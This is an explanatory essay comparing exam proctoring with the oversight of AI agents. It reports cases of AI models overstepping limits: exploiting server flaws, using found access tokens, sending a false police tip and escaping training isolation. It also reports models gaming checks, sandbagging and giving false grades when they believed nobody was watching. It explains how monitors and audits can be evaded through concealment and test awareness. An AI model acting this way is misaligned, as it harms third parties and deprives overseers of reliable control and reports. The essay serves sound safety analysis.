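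A camera may deter a student who hopes to glance at a phone, but someone who has already found a method the camera can't record has much less reason to stop. Deterrence can therefore lower the software's detection rate. Suppose 50 students plan to cheat. Of these, 40 are clumsy and the software catches half of them, while 10 are skilled and it catches 5%. If all 50 cheat, the software detects 41% of them. If the camera deters 30 of the clumsy ones, the rate falls to about 28%, even though the software is the same and fewer people get away with cheating.

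People and agents can also respond to monitoring by hiding their misconduct better. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) analyse this response mathematically. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much effort to spend on concealment.

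Suppose an agent gains 10 points from a violation and loses 100 if detected. An audit always exposes a violation that the agent hasn't hidden. A skilled agent can give up 3 points to conceal the violation, after which an audit exposes it only 20% of the time. A clumsy agent can't conceal anything.

| Share of runs audited | Clumsy agent | Skilled agent | Chance of catching the skilled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
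| 2% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 2% |
| 5% | Violates openly | Violates and conceals | 1% |
| 15% | Behaves | Violates and conceals | 3% |
| 40% | Behaves | Behaves | No violation |

At a 5% audit rate, the skilled agent expects 10 − 5 = 5 points from an open violation and 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 from a hidden one, so it hides the violation. More than doubling the audits has halved the chance of catching the agent. At 15%, auditing deters only the clumsy agent. At 40%, even a hidden violation loses the skilled agent a point on average.

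Increasing the penalty could achieve the same deterrence with fewer audits. Exam boards can't increase penalties indefinitely, but an AI developer sets the size of the penalty in a model's training objective. Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold: evidence survives concealment, the agent can't find out beforehand whether it will be audited, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward.

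If the skilled agent could erase all the evidence for 3 points, it would gain 7 from every violation, whatever the audit rate or penalty. The developer would then have to make concealment harder or honesty more rewarding. For example, giving the agent 8 points for stopping and reporting that it can't do the task would make stopping the better choice.

Gans and Holden apply this to the Hugging Face incident. The agents' message board dealt mostly with tasks that no OpenAI model had yet solved. Agents that stopped would earn no credit, and the disqualification they expected could only take away credit for the task, so they had nothing to lose by cheating. Some believed they had already been disqualified. As a result, the agents mostly responded to the check they expected by trying to defeat it.

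The model assumes that agents understand the rules and choose whatever benefits them most. That isn't always true of real agents, and a penalty written into an objective doesn't necessarily change what the trained agent prefers, as Gans and Holden acknowledge. But the advice to give credit for stopping doesn't depend much on the exact model, because an agent with an impossible task needs an acceptable way to end it.

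### Good behaviour in a suspected test

An agent that behaves well because it expects detection is a success if it always expects detection. The trouble comes when a developer uses its good behaviour in a test to predict what it will do elsewhere. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test evaluation awareness. If an agent misbehaves in a share *m* of the runs it takes to be real, never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and suspects a share *r* of tests, then

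misbehaviour seen in tests = *m*(1 − *r*).

Suppose *m* is 10% and the agent suspects half of its tests. The developer will see misbehaviour in 5% of all tests. If the next version is no better behaved but suspects 80% of its tests, the figure will fall to 2%, and the developer may think that the safety training has worked.

Some models have reasoned this way. Apollo Research asked OpenAI's o3 to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging, after telling it that an honest grade would prevent its release. The model sometimes answered honestly only because it worked out that the situation was a test. In rare cases, it believed a claim that nobody could check its reasoning and then gave a false grade.

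OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traces how such reasoning developed. During part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Alignment tests look for conduct such as deception, and none of these tests were part of this stage of training. OpenAI calls the broader habit of reasoning about graders and oversight outside the task "metagaming". In one run, o3 considered using forbidden code, realised that someone could inspect the conversation, and decided to obey its instructions.

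Metagaming didn't reliably improve behaviour. In several tests, o3 reasoned more about oversight as training went on but misbehaved about as often as before. It could also guess wrongly about what the test rewarded. In a separate experiment, OpenAI trained a model on invented documents about what graders wanted. Some said that graders rewarded finishing a task at any cost while the company's leaders demanded honesty, and others said the reverse. The model's honesty on later tests depended on what it thought the grader rewarded.

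More direct evidence comes from steering, which means changing a model's activations while it works. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, a report that accompanies a model's release, on an attempt to steer a Claude model away from test awareness. The steered model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Random changes to the activations had much smaller effects, so the disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the result. At least some of the model's good behaviour seems to have depended on test awareness.

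A developer can measure the effect of visible monitoring by running the same tasks with and without a notice, as Ghosh did. The number of cheats fell from 22 without a notice to 8 with one, which is a good reason to use a notice in ordinary work. The figure of 22 is a better predictor of what the agent does when it thinks nobody is watching, though it may still be too low if the agent suspected a test anyway.

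### Awareness that models don't mention

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. These counts can mislead once models recognise tests without mentioning them.

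*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites an example from the UK's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who counted only the unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness had dropped by about four-fifths. The higher figures aren't conclusive either, because the question may have prompted a suspicion the model hadn't had before.

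Anthropic has tried to read the suspicion from a model's activations. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that uses two more copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction, which should push the explanations toward describing what the activation represents.

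In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, the explanations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, though Claude never said so. The rate was 26% on a standard set of coding problems and below 1% in real conversations. This gap between tests and real use suggests that the method is detecting something relevant. But Anthropic warns that the explanations can be wrong and sometimes include details that aren't in the transcript. The method also takes too much compute to run on every token of a long session.

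To find out whether methods that need fewer resources work, Donnelly and colleagues needed runs in which they knew whether the model had recognised a test. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they think they are in a test. Further training taught the model to keep using the sign without mentioning it or its suspicions in its reasoning, so the researchers could use the sign to label unspoken awareness.

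The researchers applied three methods to the activations from before the sign appeared: simple probes, a tool that translates activations into likely words, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. None reliably predicted whether the sign would follow. This is discouraging, because the model mostly relied on obvious cues such as the format of a test question. It used the sign in 99.7% of runs on a well-known multiple-choice test.

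The result is weaker evidence about agents. On two sets of agent tasks, the model used the sign in at most 1.1% of runs, and in at most 6.3% even when the researchers told it that it was being evaluated. So in agent tasks, the sign's absence may not mean that the model failed to recognise a test. The experiment also didn't include Anthropic's method, and its probes looked for suspicion, whereas the FAR.AI probes detected false statements.

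*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on a single measure. In six open models, measures of evaluation awareness based on activations, the models' statements and the effects of steering on behaviour did not match. In one model family, evaluation awareness was already present before any training in how to answer users, so developers are unlikely to get rid of it by removing one late stage of training.

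### How punishing detected misconduct can reward concealment

Penalising misconduct that a monitor catches during training can teach a model to hide it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the choices in high-reward attempts more common. If the monitor's flags lower the reward, training favours attempts without flags, whether the model behaved honestly or hid its misconduct.

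Suppose honest work passes a hard coding task only 10% of the time, while cheating always passes. A pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and a flagged attempt earns −1 whether or not it passed. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 20% of cheating that the model happens to describe as routine cleanup.

| Behaviour | Average reward | Attempts before training | Attempts after some training |
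|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.1 | 800 | 500 |
| Open cheating | −0.8 | 190 | 0 |
| Hidden cheating | 0.6 | 10 | 500 |

The attempt counts in the last column are invented, but they change in the direction the rewards favour. Flags fall from about 173 to 100, while cheating attempts rise from 200 to 500. A developer who looked only at the flags would see an improvement. This can happen without any planning by the model. If its behaviour varies enough for it to stumble on a form of cheating that the monitor misses, training will reinforce it.

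A penalty above 3.5 would make honest work more rewarding than this form of hidden cheating, but training could then favour another form that the monitor catches less often. No penalty would work against a form the monitor never catches. Giving 0.7 for an accurate report of failure would raise the average reward for honest work to 0.73, which is more than the hidden cheating in the table earns. But an agent could then get almost as much by giving up immediately.

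Penalising a model's written reasoning is particularly risky, because a model can change what it writes more easily than it can learn to solve a hard problem. In 2025, OpenAI used one language model to read another's reasoning during training on coding tasks, and found the second model planning, for example, to alter the function that checked its answers. When OpenAI's researchers penalised that kind of reasoning, the model could learn to hide its intent and keep misbehaving. An activation probe might stay reliable for longer, but OpenAI warns that training against probes could also teach a model to evade them.

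Results from o3 show how hard it can be to tell improvement from concealment. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, OpenAI found metagaming in 54.9% of runs late in reinforcement learning and 2.7% in the released version. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped mentioning the reasoning about oversight that made it act well. In a sandbagging test, metagaming and misbehaviour both rose after the same stage of training.

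Anthropic has reported that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and that explanations of its activations indicated it was thinking about how to avoid detection. The case shows that thoughts of evading a check can arise during training, but it doesn't show that penalties caused the behaviour.

In October 2026 OpenAI set out a policy of keeping monitor results out of individual training rewards, which removes the direct reward for avoiding a flag. Researchers can still use a monitor to find tasks that reward cheating, then repair those tasks for every attempt instead of penalising only the attempts that got caught.

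Even when flags don't reduce reward during training, they can gradually favor models that hide misconduct. OpenAI notes that developers turn misconduct caught in real use into new tests, then work to improve their models' results on them. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags. No attempt lost reward because of a flag, but the developer may still have chosen the version that hides misconduct best. A second monitor, used neither in training nor in choosing a version, would help detect this. If flags from the usual monitor fall while the second monitor finds as much misconduct as before, the model has probably become better at hiding from the first.

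The policy alone also can't keep written reasoning informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training and some design changes improve a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make it better at controlling what it does write. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning, though its measures of these two abilities are only rough indicators.

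### How far the comparison with exam cheats goes

Exam cheats also adapt to the checks they know about, so a university that always checks for the same signs teaches its students which signs to avoid. Random audits and undisclosed checks help with both students and AI agents, because unpredictable checks are harder to prepare for.

But a student has to decide to hide cheating, whereas training can produce concealment in a model without any such decision. Training can also involve thousands of attempts, each with a reward that carries some information about the monitor, while a student may sit a few dozen exams and rarely learns exactly what triggered a flag. Any concealment learned in training is then present in every copy of the model, but a student's trick reaches only the people who hear of it.

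The developer also has an advantage over an exam board, which has to punish some of the cheats it catches or its warnings will stop deterring candidates. Candidates will learn from those punishments. A developer can stop an agent's run, undo the damage and repair the task while keeping the record of which attempt the monitor caught out of the training process.

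## When to restrict the setting instead of watching

Monitoring can detect or deter misconduct, but it leaves the opportunity in place, while restricting the setting can remove it. Instead of looking for secret copies of its client list, the accounting firm could give the agent an account that can't open the list. As long as that restriction holds, it doesn't matter how well the monitor detects this kind of copying.

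Restrictions also burden honest people and agents. A student who never meant to cheat has to travel to an exam centre, and an agent without access to the client list can't use it to correct a client's name on an invoice. Monitoring interrupts honest work mainly when it raises a false alarm.

### Exam bodies that ended most remote testing

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has more than 500,000 students, introduced remote exams during the pandemic. The Accountant reports that, after a review, ACCA concluded that these exams had become harder to supervise effectively. According to its *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams*, ACCA stopped selling remote places on 4 November 2025 for exams that students can take at any time, and moved exams with fixed sittings to centres in March 2026. Both changes exempt countries without a centre.

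To explain why ACCA was ending online exams, its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the Financial Times that cheating systems were outpacing the available safeguards, according to The Hans India's *ACCA Ends Online Exams Over AI Cheating Concerns*. The newspaper writes that the decision affects all 500,000 students, but the vast majority already chose to sit their exams in a centre.

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT entrance exam for American law schools, took longer to decide. When it moved to bring back in-person tests in August 2023, it kept the remote option because test takers wanted it, as LSAC's *The LSAT, Your Way* explains. It later suspended remote tests in China after a cheating scandal. FindLaw reports that some security experts thought the suspension too narrow, because cheating services were reportedly arranging stand-ins for test takers in other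 countries too. In February 2026 LSAC announced that almost everyone would have to use a test centre from August. Susan Krinsky, its chief of staff, called the change "another important deterrent" in a statement quoted in TaxProf Blog's *LSAC Ends Remote Testing Option* (2026).

GradPilot's *Is Remote Testing Ending?* cites LSAC data in which remote candidates were about 40% of test takers but a majority of those whose scores LSAC held back over integrity concerns. Remote candidates were therefore at least 1.5 times as likely as in-person candidates to have a score held. That fits LSAC's decision, but a held score reflects only a suspicion, and a recorded session at home may give reviewers more to be suspicious about.

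Test centres have an advantage over remote exams because they control the equipment, not because their invigilators are better. Caveon's undercover candidates found invigilators in centres little better than remote ones. LSAC's centres supply the computer, so candidates can't prepare it beforehand, and the exam software doesn't run on a machine owned by the person it monitors. Phones and impostors remain a problem, and FindLaw notes that centres may need stricter identity checks.

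### Access and the case for staying remote

The change mostly burdens people who live far from a centre. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports complaints from ACCA students that Northern Ireland has only one centre, that Devon and Cornwall have none, and that one student faces a 280-mile round trip. ACCA's exemption depends on the country, so these students don't qualify.

LSAC makes exceptions for individuals. Krinsky writes in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* that people can apply to test remotely if they live more than 180 miles or three hours' travel from a centre, or if they need a medical accommodation that a centre can't provide. The ACCA student with the 280-mile round trip lives about 140 miles away, so would qualify under LSAC's rule only if the journey took more than three hours.

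LSAC also had to find more in-person seats. In August 2025, about 10,400 of the 26,559 candidates (39%) tested remotely. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* gives a target of more than 32,000 places for August 2026.

ACCA still offers remote exams in countries without a centre, because it wants the qualification to be open to students everywhere. It also still offers one diploma, in sustainability, remotely in all countries. The Graduate Management Admission Council made a similar argument when it launched its business school exam, the GMAT, online in 2020. GradPilot quotes its claim that this improved access for people with disabilities and those far from a centre.

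Restricting remote exams can improve the monitoring of candidates who are exempt from the restriction. ACCA argues that having fewer remote exams helps it maintain effective security checks, and LSAC gives every remaining remote candidate a live human proctor and extra security. But cheats may seek the exemption, which is a reason for LSAC to ask for documents.

### Changing the task so that hidden help matters less

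An exam board can also let candidates stay at home but change what it asks of them, for example by adding an oral follow-up in which an examiner asks the candidate to explain a written answer. The examiner doesn't have to detect a phone, a friend or an AI assistant, because a candidate who got the answer from any of these may not understand it.

Suppose that 80% of candidates who had hidden help can't explain their answers in a conversation, and neither can 10% of honest candidates, some of whom are just nervous. Failing the conversation multiplies the odds that a candidate had help by eight. If 5% of all candidates had help, someone who fails still has only about a 30% chance of having had it. The board shouldn't treat failure as proof of cheating, but it can give marks for the explanation itself so that it doesn't have to decide who cheated. Ten-minute conversations with 500 candidates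 would take about 83 hours. Choosing 100 candidates at random would cut this to 17 hours, but most of those who cheated wouldn't be questioned.

Giving candidates different questions helps prevent cheating through leaks and copying. If each candidate gets 20 questions drawn at random from a bank of 200, someone who has obtained 50 of the 200 will, on average, have already seen 5 of their 20. If every candidate gets the same 20 questions, a leak of 20 could reveal the whole exam. But an AI assistant can answer questions it has never seen, so varying them does little to stop candidates from getting help during the exam.

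In an open-resource exam, candidates may use notes, books or the internet, so looking at a second screen no longer breaks a rule. A board that also allows AI assistants has even less to police, but its exam then measures how well candidates work with AI. That may suit a data analysis course but be useless for checking whether a future accountant understands a balance sheet. An impostor can also still sit an open-resource exam.

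A board can also give less weight to the part of a course where hidden help is easiest, as Serrano did at Brown.

### Restrictions for agents

Each of these measures has a rough equivalent for agents.

| Exam measure | Agent measure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No phones in the room | Only the permissions that the task needs | The agent misuses a permission it does need |
| No internet connection | No live internet | Misconduct inside the developer's own systems, or a flaw in the isolation |
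| No certificate until someone has reviewed the session | Approval before an irreversible action | A hurried approval, or harmful steps that look acceptable one by one |
| Oral follow-up | A direct check of the result | A side task that leaves the result correct |

Removing permissions often doesn't interfere with the task, because developers tend to give agents more access than the task requires. The accounting agent needs to read the invoices and the bank statement and write a report. If it can't open the client list or send anything outside the firm, it can't copy or leak the list by the usual routes.

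Approval works best when it is rare, because an employee who gets 200 requests a day will start to approve them without looking. The firm should therefore require approval for actions it can't undo, such as sending a payment or deleting records, and leave routine file changes to the monitor. Approving one action at a time can also miss a larger problem. OpenAI found that its long-running model split a forbidden action into steps that looked acceptable, so the person approving needs to see what the steps do together.

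A direct check tests the work itself. For example, a short program can confirm that every invoice the agent matched has the same amount and payer as a line in the bank statement. This makes it hard to cheat on the assigned task, but it can't detect copying. The firm can also keep only the checked report and delete the agent's workspace after each run, which removes any copies left there but not those the agent has already sent elsewhere.

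### The false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic chose restriction over monitoring for its own tests. Its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government websites.

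Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case, using details from Anthropic's report. In a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent a message claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

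Anthropic found the message on 28 September, 72 days later, and the police, who learned of it on 7 October, called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the harm was small because the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to officers. Anthropic had no control over that filter.

This wasn't clearly a hidden side task, because the model had been told to perform example tasks and Anthropic thinks it was producing sample content without meaning to mislead anyone. Even a perfect monitor for concealed aims might have passed the run. Blocking form submissions would have prevented the tip whatever the model's motive.

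Other cases took more effort. Claude Mythos 5 found an access token on a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool it needed on a university's server, so it found a flaw in the server and used it to run commands there. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

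Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Tying the end of the restriction to the monitor's sensitivity is sensible, but Anthropic sets no numerical threshold for "reliably". Its new tools blocked every case in the report when it tested them, but the designers already knew about those cases. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told TechCrunch that the disclosure shows the need for independent verification.

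The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar change. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it usually did at the time. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

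### Restrictions that fail

A restriction can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude was told it had no internet access. A configuration error had connected it, and it gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of these incidents. It missed the fourth because the search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access.

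A developer that believes an agent is isolated may see little reason to monitor it. If that belief is wrong, the run may have neither effective isolation nor a monitor. OpenAI made this mistake before the Hugging Face incident. Developers should test isolation with known escape methods, just as they test monitors with planted cases.

Anthropic has since combined blocking with monitoring. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay that made the police tip impossible to recall, but only for attempts the classifier flags.

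### How OpenAI divides the work

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets different safeguards for three stages of a model's life. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises them.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated training and tests | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff's real work, with access to the internet, Slack and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
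| Public release | Customers' work | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI relies most on containment during research because a model in training hasn't finished its safety training, and OpenAI can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without internet access, behind three layers of isolation, and has its strongest models try to break out. Once staff start using a model for real work, containment would make it much less useful, so OpenAI relies more on other safeguards. It monitors all use of these models at both stages.

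OpenAI needs both containment and monitoring, as an escape last September shows, when containment failed and monitoring limited how long the failure lasted. On 20 September, an agent in training found a flaw in the network's address system and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work didn't stop until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent blocks.

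OpenAI has also shortened the time between deciding to stop a model and stopping it. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision. In the September case, most of the delay came before that decision. OpenAI now stops a research job automatically if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. For security alerts in general, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that staff have 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm before the process stops. Half an hour is quick for a human investigation, but an agent can send a stolen file in seconds.

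### A decision rule

A developer choosing whether to add a restriction can compare its cost with the damage it would prevent. Suppose that an agent makes *N* runs a year, that a share *b* of them contain a harmful side task, and that each one does damage *H* if nobody stops it. Monitoring stops a share *u* in time. The restriction would prevent a share *g* of the damage that remains, and costs *K* a year. The restriction is worth adding if

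*NbH*(1 − *u*)*g* > *K*.

A monitor's speed affects *u*. A monitor that catches every case, but only an hour after the damage is done, has a sensitivity of 100% and a *u* of zero. The developer should also use the lowest plausible sensitivity given its test results, which is about 68% for a monitor that caught 40 of 50 planted cases.

The hardest number to find is *b*, so it helps to calculate the rate at which the restriction would just pay for itself:

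break-even rate = *K* / (*NH*(1 − *u*)*g*).

The developer then has to ask whether it can rule out a rate that high. The table applies this question to two invented agents. One matches invoices inside the accounting firm, where a secret copy does no harm until somebody misuses it. The other has live internet access and tests how well a model can attack software.

| | Invoice agent | Attack-testing agent |
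|---|---|---|
| Runs a year | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Damage from each case not stopped | $500 | $1 million |
| Share stopped in time by monitoring | 60% | 50% |
| Possible restriction | An employee approves every file it saves | Offline copies of the sites it needs |
| Share of remaining damage prevented | 90% | 90% |
| Yearly cost of the restriction | $36,000 | $225,000 |
| Break-even rate | 2% of runs | 0.05% of runs |

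For the invoice agent, approving every file pays for itself only if more than 2% of runs contain a harmful side task. The firm can check this by closely reviewing about 150 randomly chosen runs. If reviewers able to recognise such side tasks find none, the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, and it should rely on monitoring instead. It should still remove the agent's access to the client list. If removing access prevented the same share of the damage and cost $900 a year, it would pay for itself at a rate of one run in 2,000.

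For the attack-testing agent, the monitor has caught all 300 planted cases, but half of the real attacks would do their damage before anyone could stop them. Ruling out the break-even rate of 0.05% would take about 6,000 clean runs, six times as many as the agent makes in a year. The UK institute saw unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs. Even if only one in 100 such actions did $1 million of damage, that would be about 0.2% of runs, four times the break-even rate. The developer should run the agent offline and keep monitoring it in case the isolation fails.

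A better monitor could change that answer. If tests showed that a classifier blocked 99% of attacks before they ran, the break-even rate would rise to 2.5%. At a rate of 0.2%, live internet access would then be worth the remaining risk, provided that an attack could cost no more than $1 million. If a single missed attack could do irreparable damage, the developer should not rely on an average cost, and should keep the restriction even when the rate is below break-even.
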